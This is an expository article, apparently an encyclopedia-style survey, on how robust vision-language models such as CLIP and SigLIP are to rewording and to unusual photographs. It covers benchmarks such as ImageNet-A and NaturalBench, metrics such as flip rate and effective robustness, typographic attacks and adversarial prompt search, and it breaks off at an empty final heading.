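# Robustness of vision-language models to natural semantic variation: what standard benchmarks miss

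## Vision-language models, standard benchmarks and natural variation

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that processes images and text together. Some VLMs score how well an image matches a sentence, while others write answers to questions about an image. Researchers usually rank VLMs by their accuracy, called the headline score, on a benchmark, a fixed test set in which each question has one wording and each concept appears in a familiar sort of picture. Users word their questions differently, and their photographs often look nothing like the benchmark's. A growing body of research therefore varies the wording or the scene in ways that would not trouble a person, and checks whether the models still answer correctly.

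### Two kinds of model

A dual encoder consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The model scores how well an image and a text match by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The best-known dual encoder is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training compares every image with every text, raising the similarity of the N original pairs and lowering that of the N² − N mismatched ones.

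A trained dual encoder can sort pictures into categories without any further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The tester writes each category name into a template such as "a photo of a dog", encodes all the resulting sentences, encodes the picture, and computes the cosine similarity s between the picture and each sentence. A softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities:

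p(category k) = exp(τ·s_k) / Σ_j exp(τ·s_j)

Here τ is a scaling factor that the model learned in training, and the category with the highest probability is the model's answer. The sentences are part of the classifier, so changing them changes the result. Radford and colleagues found that replacing the bare category name with "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, by 1.3 percentage points. Combining 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. Bare names are a problem partly because they can be ambiguous. In ImageNet, for example, "crane" can mean either the bird or the construction machine.

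SigLIP, a dual encoder from Google DeepMind, keeps CLIP's two-network design but changes the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. CLIP's softmax loss compares each picture's true text with all the other texts in the batch, and each text's true picture with all the other pictures, so that only relative scores count. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) proposed a sigmoid loss that treats every picture-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question, with a learned bias term to offset the much larger number of non-matching pairs. The change applies to training, and for zero-shot classification testers typically still apply a softmax to SigLIP's scores across the candidate categories, as *BiCLIP* (2026), a paper on adapting dual encoders to new domains, explains.

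An answering model joins an image encoder to a large language model and replies in text. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one such model, Qwen3-VL, which has three parts. The image encoder is the image half of SigLIP-2, a later version of SigLIP, with some extra training. A small two-layer network then compresses each 2 × 2 block of image features into one "visual token", a vector of the size the language model expects. The language model reads these tokens along with the question and writes the answer. Reusing an image encoder in this way is common. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) notes that the answering models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use CLIP's image encoder.

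The vision encoder determines what visual information the language model receives. For this reason, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares all 210 combinations of 70 encoders and three language models. A weakness in how CLIP or SigLIP encodes images may carry over to answering models built on it, but a weakness in how CLIP encodes text won't necessarily do so, because answering models of this design discard the text encoder and process text with their language model.

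### What a benchmark holds fixed

The benchmark version of ImageNet consists of photographs from Flickr and other search engines in 1,000 object categories, with one correct label per picture. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that the organisers chose a fixed subset of categories and images to give everyone the same test, while the larger ImageNet collection kept growing. When testers evaluate a dual encoder on this benchmark, they also fix the sentence template or set of templates.

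VQA v2 tests visual question answering with about 1.1 million pairs of questions and everyday photographs from the COCO collection. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) had ten people answer the question in each pair, and the scoring script compares the model's short answer with theirs. MMBench has 3,217 multiple-choice questions, each with two to four options, covering 20 abilities such as locating objects and reading text. In *MMBench*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) chose multiple choice partly because matching free text is crude and can mark "bicycle" wrong when the reference answer is "bike". Both benchmarks word each question only one way.

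Benchmarks stay fixed because two models' scores are comparable only if both models take the same test. But the average counts one answer per question, so it doesn't measure whether the model would have given the same answer if the question had been phrased differently.

In MMBench, Liu and colleagues tested this problem directly by asking each question several times with the options in rotated order. They gave credit only if the model was right every time, a rule they named CircularEval. In their worked example, a model asked to count apples picks the correct option in three of the four rotations and gets no credit. On the public part of the benchmark, GPT-4v, OpenAI's image-reading model of the time, fell from 85.1 per cent in a single pass to 74.3 per cent under this rule. LLaVA-v1.5-7B fell from 73.7 to 62.5, and OpenFlamingo v2 from 36.7 to 2.6. These models date from 2023 and early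 2024, so the figures do not show current ability, but the gap between the two scoring methods does not depend on the year.

Lucky guesses could account for roughly six of the eleven points that GPT-4v lost, since a model that knew 74 per cent of the answers and guessed blindly among four options for the rest would score about 81 per cent in a single pass. The remaining loss suggests that on some questions the model favoured the right option but did not choose it consistently. The test was also mild, because it changed only the order of the options and not the question or the picture.

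### Natural variation, pixel noise and blur

In computer vision, "robustness" has long meant something other than robustness to natural semantic variation. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish two older senses. Adversarial robustness is worst-case accuracy, when someone has computed a small change to the pixels to fool the classifier under test. Corruption robustness is average accuracy over ordinary damage to the image. They built a benchmark for corruption robustness with 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, at five strengths each.

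Natural semantic variation is a change of wording or scene that occurs in ordinary use and that people handle easily. For example, a user might write "sofa" instead of "couch" or rephrase a question as an instruction, or a photograph might show a dog on a staircase when most photographs of dogs show a lawn. Nobody has optimised the change against a particular model, and it need not damage the image. Jia and colleagues similarly argue that VLM robustness now has to cover the range of meanings that language expresses as well as pixel-level corruption.

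In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. Synthetic changes are deliberate modifications of existing images, while natural changes come from using unmodified photographs from other sources. The classifiers predate CLIP and took no text, so the finding is a reason to test VLMs separately on natural variation but does not show how well they handle it.

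The border between natural semantic variation and image degradation is not perfectly sharp. *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing how vision-language models respond to altered prompts, treats blurring, brightening and rotating a picture as the visual counterpart of rewording a question. People do take blurred photographs, but blur is still better kept separate from natural semantic variation because it degrades the picture without changing the scene.

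### Four kinds of change

A test item might pair a photograph of two dogs on grass, a large brown one and a small white one, with the question "How many dogs are in the picture?" The right answer is "two". A tester can edit the question or the photograph, and either edit may or may not change the right answer.

| | The right answer is still "two" | The right answer is different |
|---|---|---|
| **New wording, same photograph** | "Count the dogs in this photo." | "How many white dogs are in the picture?" (one) |
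| **New photograph, same wording** | Two other dogs, on a beach at dusk | The same lawn with a third dog (three) |

A model should keep its output the same when a variation leaves the right answer unchanged (invariance) and change its output when the right answer changes (sensitivity). The pairing comes from the testing of language software. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) defined an invariance test, which alters an input without altering its label and checks that the prediction stays the same, and a directional expectation test, which checks that the prediction moves in a stated way. Both tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so they work on unlabelled material. Schmalfuss and colleagues applied the scheme to VLMs with 11 variations that cover all four cells of the table.

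Testing invariance alone would reward a model that ignores the image. A model that answers "two" to every question beginning "How many" would pass with "Count the dogs" (provided it treats that as the same question) and with the dogs on the beach, but fail on the white dog and the third dog. A model could plausibly learn to answer this way, since Goyal and colleagues found that "2" was the correct answer to 39 per cent of the "How many" questions in the first version of VQA.

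They built VQA v2 to remove that shortcut, and their method corresponds to the bottom right cell of the table. For each question, workers looked at 24 photographs similar to the original and picked one on which the question still made sense but had a different answer. They found no suitable picture for 22 per cent of the questions, and in about 9 per cent of cases the new picture had the same majority answer as the original. Even so, the best model tested, trained on the old questions, dropped from 60.4 per cent on the old test to 54.2 per cent on the balanced one. VQA v2 therefore tests sensitivity to the image to some extent, but it has no equivalent test for wording.

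A dual encoder outputs a similarity score rather than an answer, so the two properties take a slightly different form. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, asks that the score stay steady when a caption's style changes and fall when the caption is changed to contradict the picture. For the picture of two dogs, "a photo of two dogs on the grass" should score about the same as "two dogs on the grass", and "three dogs on the grass" should score lower. Lee found that the usual measures of image and caption retrieval largely fail to show how well a model does on either property.

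### Accuracy, consistency and flip rate

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Consistency is the share of pairs of original and altered inputs on which the model's two answers match or differ as they should. Schmalfuss and colleagues define it without regard to correctness. The two answers must match after a rewording that keeps the right answer, and differ after a change of meaning. The second condition is lenient because any different answer satisfies it. If a third dog is added to a picture of two and the model's answer changes from "two" to "seven", the model counts as consistent. Tests of sensitivity to changes in meaning therefore need to report accuracy as well.

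The flip rate is how often a model's answer changes when a question is paraphrased, meaning reworded without changing its meaning. With one paraphrase per question, it equals 1 minus the consistency. With several, the rate per question differs from the rate per pair, so a paper has to state which one it reports. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the flip rate as a model's rate of changed predictions divided by that of AlexNet, an early image classifier, so their flip rates are relative and not comparable with plain percentages.

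The table below gives invented answers from three models to four questions about the dogs. Each cell shows the answer to the original wording, then the answer to a paraphrase.

| Question (right answer) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many dogs are there? (two) | two, two | two, two | three, three |
| What colour is the larger dog? (brown) | brown, brown | brown, brown | black, black |
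| What are they standing on? (grass) | grass, grass | grass, sand | sand, sand |
| Which side is the smaller dog on? (left) | right, right | right, left | right, right |
| **Accuracy, original wording** | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| **Accuracy, paraphrase** | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| **Flip rate** | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Model C is perfectly consistent but always wrong. Models A and B have the same average accuracy, and rewording the questions changes neither average. However, rewording changes half of Model B's answers. Its answer about the grass goes from right to wrong and its answer about the smaller dog goes from wrong to right, so the two changes cancel out. A study that reports only average accuracy before and after rewording would find no effect on Model B.

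A model's accuracy on the original wordings and its accuracy on the paraphrases together limit how often its answers can flip. If a question has one right answer and the model's answer changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong. A model that scores 90 per cent on both sets can therefore flip on at most 20 per cent of the questions, and a model that scores 99 per cent on both can flip on at most 2 per cent. A score from a single wording, however high, sets no upper limit on the flip rate.

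## Real photographs selected because models fail on them

Testers can use unedited photographs to look for natural variation that makes a model fail. They run a model on a large number of ordinary photographs and keep only the ones it gets wrong, a method called adversarial filtering. People usually find the remaining pictures easy. But each one is in the test because some model failed on it, which makes the scores harder to interpret than those of an ordinary benchmark.

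### Building ImageNet-A

The best-known set of this kind is ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). The researchers built it because ImageNet's test pictures tend to be simple, clear close-ups. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, leaving out rare ones such as "snow leopard" and ones so similar that confusing them would be forgivable, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They then downloaded user-labelled photographs from sites such as Flickr and the wildlife observation site iNaturalist.

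The researchers filtered the photographs with two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. One had extra training on the 200 categories, and the other was an ordinary ImageNet model with its outputs restricted to them. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. The researchers deleted a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct category more than 15 per cent confidence.

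Some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, were far more common than others, so a second round of filtering kept at most 15 photographs for each type of mistake. Graduate students then hand-picked clear pictures that showed only one of the categories, which left 7,500 photographs.

| Stage | Dragonfly photographs left |
|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 |
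| Limit on repeated confusions | 1,452 |
| Selection by hand | 80 |

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students could classify about 90 per cent of the final pictures correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17 per cent, although ordinary classifiers usually reach 90 per cent or more on normal ImageNet pictures of the same 200 categories. ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family, scored 6.1 per cent, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer with a quite different architecture, scored 28.2 per cent. The filter had therefore selected pictures that exposed weaknesses shared by many classifiers of the time.

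After looking through tens of thousands of candidate pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that classifiers often relied on an object's surroundings. The networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and snow with shovels. Across a series of frames of a swimming alligator, the prediction jumped between unrelated categories, including a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. These are impressions, and the researchers did not count how often each kind of error occurred. Training against worst-case pixel noise lowered accuracy to 1.68 per cent.

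### What the filter does to the scores

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each get 1,000 of 10,000 photographs wrong, and 400 of those errors are on the same photographs. Both are 90 per cent accurate. If a tester keeps only the 1,000 photographs that A got wrong, A scores zero on the new test and B scores 60 per cent. Filtering with B instead would swap the scores, so the 60-point gap comes from the choice of filtering model.

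A model scores lower the more its errors resemble those of the filtering model. The scores alone don't show whether DeiT-base beat ResNet-152 on ImageNet-A because it was better at recognising objects in odd settings, because it was less like a ResNet-50, or both.

ImageNet-A also doesn't measure how often classifiers fail in ordinary use. About 11 per cent of the dragonfly photographs remained after the ResNet-50 filter, but this isn't an error rate. The filter removed a photograph if the model classified just one of twenty crops correctly, which lowers the figure. The remaining photographs could also include some that were mislabelled or in which nobody could make out a dragonfly, which would raise it. The later limit on confusions and selection by hand mean that the final dataset doesn't reflect how often failures occur. A model that scores 30 per cent on ImageNet-A could fail on 2 per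 cent of the photographs its users take, or on 20 per cent.

### CLIP and effective robustness

In 2021, Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven natural test sets, including ImageNet-A, sketches, video frames and ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles. An ordinary ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet. Used as a zero-shot classifier, CLIP shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the seven sets by up to 75 per cent.

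Better classifiers tend to do better on every test, so a higher score on an unusual test set may only reflect a better model overall. Taori and colleagues proposed a measure, effective robustness, that takes this into account. They plotted the accuracy of many ordinary classifiers on ImageNet against their accuracy on the shifted test set. After a logit transformation, which replaces an accuracy p with ln(p / (1 − p)), the points lie close to a straight line. The line gives a function β that predicts accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on ImageNet:

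effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

For example, if classifiers that score 75 per cent on ImageNet typically score 50 per cent on a shifted set, a model that scores 75 per cent on ImageNet and 62 per cent on the shifted set has an effective robustness of 12 points. All the zero-shot CLIP models in the 2021 tests had much higher effective robustness than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

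Most of this advantage disappeared when Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet by fitting a simple classifier to its image features, using ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 per cent, while average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly. Full fine-tuning, which also changes the image encoder, can reduce accuracy on shifted sets more. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), fine-tuning one CLIP model on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.4 to 81.3 per cent but lowered its ImageNet-A accuracy from 50.1 to 36.6 per cent.

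CLIP's lead on ImageNet-A also depends on the classifier it is compared with. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models with standard ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture. With a ResNet-50, CLIP scored 22.8 per cent on ImageNet-A and the standard classifier scored 0.8, but with the vision transformer ViT-B/16, CLIP scored 49.4 and the standard classifier 50.6. CLIP's lead in the ResNet comparison is partly an effect of the filter, which removed every image a standard ResNet-50 could recognise. But CLIP's robustness extended beyond ImageNet-A. The ViT-B/16 version beat the standard classifier by 10 points on sketches, despite scoring 17 points lower on ImageNet itself.

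The most likely source of CLIP's robustness is its training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP-style models trained only on ImageNet pictures and their original captions were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures. Learning from language was therefore not enough by itself to improve robustness.

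"Effective robustness" also depends on which reference test is used. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Shi and co-authors that CLIP's advantage vanishes when the prediction uses a second reference test set as well as ImageNet. This could be because standard classifiers do unusually well on ImageNet, having trained on it, which would make their drop on other tests look larger.

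### Image encoders in 2025 and 2026

Recent encoders have largely caught up with people on ImageNet-A. *TuringViT* (2026), a paper from the carmaker XPeng, compares the company's new encoder with three from 2025. All four are used as zero-shot classifiers, and the figures are percentages.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileCLIP2-L | 81.9 | 69.0 | 75.3 |
| SigLIP2-L | 83.1 | 84.3 | 84.4 |
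| Seed1.5-ViT | 83.6 | 85.5 | 79.2 |
| TuringViT-24L | 83.9 | 89.7 | 81.1 |

Three of the four score higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, which is less surprising given that ImageNet-A has only 200 categories and leaves out the easily confused ones. TuringViT's 89.7 per cent is about equal to a rough 2019 estimate of human accuracy. The best encoders now correctly classify most of these photographs, which nearly every classifier once got wrong.

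The four encoders are within 2 points of one another on ImageNet but almost 21 points apart on ImageNet-A, so ImageNet-A can still reveal differences that the ImageNet score hides. However, the ranking does not hold for other kinds of variation, since SigLIP2-L leads on ObjectNet. Part of the difference on ImageNet-A may also come from image resolution rather than understanding of unusual scenes. In a smaller training experiment, *TuringViT* reports that training the encoder on images of varying size and shape raised ImageNet-A accuracy from 57.2 to 75.0 per cent. MobileCLIP2-L, which came last, took images at only 224 × 224 pixels.

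### Misleading words in the picture

A typographic attack places misleading text in an image, such as a label that names the wrong object. An attacker can do this with pen and paper, without computation or access to the model. *Dyslexify* (2025), which proposes a defence for CLIP, credits the idea to Goh and co-authors (2021) and lists later work that used written text to mislead question-answering models or get past their safety filters. CLIP is vulnerable because it learned to match pictures with text, and parts of its network respond both to an object and to its written name.

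RTA-100 is a set of 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories, made to test this weakness. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) describes how the researchers wrote the name of a wrong category on a coloured tag, attached it to an object and photographed it with an iPhone from between 10 centimetres and 2 metres away. They varied the font, tag colour and ink colour at random. One picture shows a frisbee labelled "pen".

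The RTA-100 photographers staged their images by adding a tag that they expected to mislead CLIP, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by searching existing photographs for model failures. People often photograph objects with words on them, but the words rarely name a different object, so RTA-100 is at the edge of what counts as natural variation.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), an undefended CLIP model correctly classified 66 per cent of the RTA-100 photographs of tagged objects, and the best defences raised this to 73 per cent. Without a score for the same objects untagged, these figures don't show how much the tags lowered accuracy.

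The pilot study by Wang and colleagues makes the missing comparison between CLIP models and standard ImageNet classifiers, though with text added by computer. For every picture in ImageNet's validation set, they picked a wrong category at random and wrote its name on the picture in several places. They did the same with CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures. They report that CLIP models were on average 34.7 points less accurate than the standard classifiers across the two sets.

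That gap overstates the effect of the text because CLIP was already less accurate on the clean pictures. The table below shows both conditions for ImageNet, in percentages.

| Architecture | Model | Clean pictures | With misleading text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.1 | 68.7 | 7.5 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 59.9 | 22.6 | 37.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard | 84.2 | 80.1 | 4.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 66.9 | 45.6 | 21.4 |

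CLIP still lost far more than the standard classifiers did. Its ResNet-50 version gave the exact category written on the picture 40 per cent of the time, against 0.03 per cent for the standard classifier. Standard classifiers have never learned to connect written words with categories, so for them the text is only clutter that covers part of the picture. The training that made CLIP more robust to sketches and odd settings also seems to have given it this weakness. The models are from 2021, so the figures do not describe current encoders. A later audit of 22 models reuses both RTA-100 and ImageNet-A.

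### Building NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* (2024) applies a related selection method to visual question answering. Each test group has two similar photographs and two questions, and each question has a different answer for each photograph. VQA v2 also paired similar photographs with different answers, but people had to search for suitable photographs by hand. *NaturalBench* automated most of this work in three steps.

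**Finding confusing pairs.** They started with Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with captions written by people. Take two photographs i₀ and i₁ with captions t₀ and t₁, and let S(i, t) be a model's score for how well an image and a text match. A model mismatches the pair if any wrong combination beats a right one that shares its image or its caption:

S(i₀, t₀) < S(i₀, t₁), or S(i₀, t₀) < S(i₁, t₀), or S(i₁, t₁) < S(i₀, t₁), or S(i₁, t₁) < S(i₁, t₀)

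The researchers found about 2,000 pairs that both CLIP and BLIP-2, another image-text model, mismatched. Annotators removed about 800 of these because one caption fitted both photographs, so the models had made no real mistake.

They gave ChatGPT the two captions, without the photographs, and told it to write one question with the answer "yes" for the first caption and "no" for the second, and another with the answers reversed. They used a variant of this instruction to produce multiple-choice questions with two options.

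ChatGPT wrote the questions from captions, which leave out much of what a photograph shows, so some questions failed. For example, it asked whether a motorcyclist was wearing a red and white uniform, but the answer was "yes" for both photographs. Two annotators therefore checked each photograph and chose one of the two answers or "unanswerable". An item stayed in only if both chose the correct answer.

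The English part of NaturalBench, which also includes pictures from DOCCI, a collection with long captions, has 7,600 items in 1,900 groups of four. Each item is one question about one photograph.

NaturalBench filtered its photographs using models that match images with text, but it tests models that answer questions, so it targets the tested models less directly than ImageNet-A did. However, many question-answering models contain CLIP's image encoder, and photographs that CLIP confuses might be unfairly hard for them. The published scores only weakly support this concern. Three of the tested models use the same language model, Qwen2-7B, with different image encoders. Molmo, which uses CLIP's encoder, got all four items right in 26.7 per cent of groups, compared with 28.8 per cent for LLaVA-OneVision, which uses SigLIP's, and 29.1 per cent for Qwen2-VL, which uses another encoder. These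 differences are small, and the three models were also trained differently.

### Blind baselines

A blind baseline tests a model without showing it the image, to measure how much of a benchmark's score it can get from text alone. This is often a large share. MMBench asks whether the African elephant is the smallest or the largest land animal, which a model can answer from general knowledge. Other questions can be guessed because one answer is far more common. In MME, a popular yes-or-no benchmark, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5 per cent of the time.

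To test how well a model can do using such patterns alone, the NaturalBench paper split each of several benchmarks in half. It trained GPT-3.5, a language model that received no images, on the questions and answers in one half and tested it on the other. GPT-3.5 did much better than chance, and on some benchmarks it matched LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model trained on the same half with the images. On NaturalBench, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. Researchers run similar text-only tests in radiology, where a confident answer that ignores the scan could harm patients.

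Pairing prevents a blind model from scoring well because the model receives the same input for both photographs. If it always answers a given question the same way, it will be right for one photograph and wrong for the other, so it scores exactly 50 per cent on single items and never gets a question right for both photographs. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), which uses NaturalBench to train and test models' use of images, also states that a model that ignores the image scores 50 on single items and 0 on whole groups.

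### Group accuracy and the gap to people

*NaturalBench* defines four scores, each stricter than or as strict as the one before:

- Item accuracy is the share of single image-question pairs that the model gets right. Chance is 50 per cent.
- Question accuracy gives a point only if the model answers a question correctly for both photographs. Chance is 25 per cent.
- Image accuracy gives a point only if the model answers both questions about a photograph correctly. Chance is also 25 per cent.
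- Group accuracy gives a point only if the model gets all four items in a group right. Chance is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent.

A model can have low group accuracy even when its accuracy on single questions is fairly high. If it is right on 90 per cent of items and its errors are independent, it gets all four items right in about 66 per cent of groups (0.9⁴). The table compares the actual scores with this prediction, calculated as each model's item accuracy raised to the fourth power. All figures are percentages.

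| | Item accuracy | Group accuracy if errors were independent | Actual group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 90.4 | 92.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 55.0 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 47.9 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 44.3 | 39.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9 | 22.5 | 14.8 |
| BLIP-2 (smaller version) | 56.2 | 10.0 | 2.1 |

The paper's main claim is that models lag far behind people, whose performance is "above 90%". The comparison is fair because it uses group accuracy for both, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of score. o3 trails people by 37.0 points in group accuracy (the paper's caption gives 30, which is inconsistent with its own figures) and by 11.4 points in item accuracy. GPT-4o trails them by 52.5 and 15.9 points. Error rates on single items may show the difference most clearly. People got 2.5 per cent of items wrong and o3 got 13.9 per cent wrong, between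 five and six times as many.

The selection also widens the gap between human and model scores by lowering the models' scores and raising the human score. The researchers chose photographs that two models had confused, then kept only questions on which two people agreed. A different group of three people supplied the human score, but they still benefited from questions that others had found clear. The same is true of ImageNet-A, where people removed unclear pictures.

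Weaker models get fewer groups right than they would if their errors were independent. BLIP-2 beats chance on single items, but on groups it scores below the 6.25 per cent expected from random guessing. This is because these models tend to repeat an answer, often "yes", whichever photograph they are given. Their errors are therefore spread across many groups, and a single error makes the whole group count as wrong.

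To measure how much this tendency lowers scores, NaturalBench compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible answers, and shifted the cut-off so that the model gave each answer for exactly two of the four items. GPT-4o's group accuracy then rose from 40.5 to 75.6 per cent. GPT-4o could evidently tell many of the photographs apart but too often gave the same answer for both. The adjusted score isn't comparable with the original, because the adjustment relies on knowing that the answers are balanced, which a model can't know about a user's question. It also raises the score for pure guessing from 6.25 to about 17 per cent, since there are only six ways to choose two items out of four.

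### Newer answering models

Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, tested 11 small open models on NaturalBench. InternVL-3.0-8B had the highest item accuracy at 79.8 per cent, followed by Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 78.7. Newer versions from the same families did worse, with Qwen3-VL-8B at 76.0 per cent and InternVL-3.5-8B at 71.4. This suggests that small models can improve on other benchmarks without improving on NaturalBench. Gu and colleagues included no large closed models, and the strongest one in the NaturalBench paper, o3, is from the spring of 2025, so neither set of scores shows how the best models of late 2026 would do.

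*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test for somewhat newer closed models. In October 2025, each student in a graduate course on AI had to propose five questions that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. The researchers removed duplicates, unclear questions and ones that proved too easy for models or too hard for people, which left 235. Only about 43 of these combine an image with a question and ask for an answer in text. The rest are text-only puzzles or requests to draw something.

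Gemini 3.1 Pro got 66.9 per cent of the questions with images right, averaged over four attempts, compared with 58.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 48.8 per cent for the best open model, Qwen3.5-122B. Each score has a standard error of 6 or 7 points because there are so few questions, so the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 may be due to chance. Counting objects remained difficult, and no model got more than about 57 per cent of those questions right.

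GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were current when the students wrote their questions, scored only 37.8 and 36.0 per cent. Some of the improvement since then is probably real, but some would result from how the questions were selected. The students kept questions that the chatbots of October 2025 failed, so a later model that was no better overall but made different mistakes would score higher. Santelmo and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may be biased towards the weaknesses of the two models that most students used. They have no human score, so the claim that the questions are "easy for people" rests on the judgement of the students and reviewers.

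Models have kept improving since July 2026. *AdaLoop* (2026), an October paper on visual reasoning, tests several newer models on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws, folding and counting points. GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6 per cent of the standard puzzles and 80.6 per cent of a set that differed from them systematically. Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.6 and 73.0, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3 and 48.7. These puzzles are not photographs selected because models failed on them, so the scores cannot replace results on NaturalBench, but they make it risky to assume that the newest models still fail where 2025 models did.

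## Generated and edited images

Two photographs of dogs usually differ in many ways, such as the breed, light, angle and background. If a model recognises one dog and misses the other, it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Image generators make a picture from a written description, and image editors alter an existing picture on instruction. With these tools, researchers can change one property of a scene and keep the rest nearly constant. For example, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns an octagonal stop sign into a diamond-shaped one and leaves the rest of the picture alone. However, a generated picture may not match its description, so someone has to check it.

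### A search for difficult descriptions

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, looked for ordinary words that produce pictures an image classifier gets wrong. They wrote a template sentence describing an animal, with seven slots for number, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and angle of view. Each slot has a list of possible words, such as "sunny" and "humid" for weather. The animal's name stays fixed, as does an instruction that it face forward and fill most of the scene. A completed template might describe two green dogs in glasses stretching on a lawn on a foggy day. They sent each sentence to Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and ran the classifier on the resulting pictures.

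There are too many combinations to try them all, so they used a genetic algorithm, a search method that recombines the most successful candidates over several generations. Each sentence p receives a fitness score:

F(p) = (share of its pictures that the classifier gets wrong) + λ · (CLIP similarity to the true class)

The second term is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and for a text such as "a photo of a cat". Without it, the search could succeed by producing pictures with no recognisable cat. The researchers set λ to 0.1. If the classifier gets six of eight pictures wrong and the similarity is 0.25, the fitness is 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.775.

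For each animal, the search began with 20 sentences made of random words and ran for eight generations. In each generation, the algorithm picked pairs of parent sentences with a probability proportional to their fitness, and filled each slot of a new sentence with the word from one parent or the other (crossover). Every word then had a 1 per cent chance of changing to another word from the same list (mutation). The new sentences survived with a probability also proportional to their fitness (selection). Finally, the algorithm took the sentence with the lowest fitness and deleted two of its words, chosen at random, from the lists. In a separate test, these deletions cut the number of requests to the image generator from 201 to 127.

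### Searched words and random words

The main target was ResNet-101, an ordinary image classifier trained on ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues also tested a version trained further on Animals-10, a set of about 28,000 photographs of the ten animals in the experiment. They compared the search with three simpler ways of writing the descriptions. The first was a plain prompt such as "generate an image of dog", the second filled the slots with random words, and the third was combinatorial testing, a software-testing technique that systematically covers the possible combinations of settings with few tests. Each method produced 160 pictures per animal. The table shows the percentage that the classifier got wrong.

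| Source of the description | ImageNet version | Animals-10 version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Random words | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| Combinatorial testing | 37.6 | 31.5 |
| Genetic search | 84.7 | 85.7 |

The 84.7 per cent figure shows that the search works but, like a score on ImageNet-A, it doesn't indicate how often the classifier fails in ordinary use. The random-word figure is a closer estimate because nobody chose those descriptions by looking at the classifier's answers. It is probably still too high, since random selection produces green horses about as often as brown ones.

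The averages also hide large differences between animals. For the same random-word descriptions, the ImageNet version misclassified 76.5 per cent of the dogs but only 3.0 per cent of the chickens, while the Animals-10 version misclassified 12.7 per cent of the dogs and 46.8 per cent of the chickens. Zhu and colleagues suggest that uneven training data is responsible, since ImageNet has 118 subcategories of dog and only one of horse.

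### Tests on real photographs and other models

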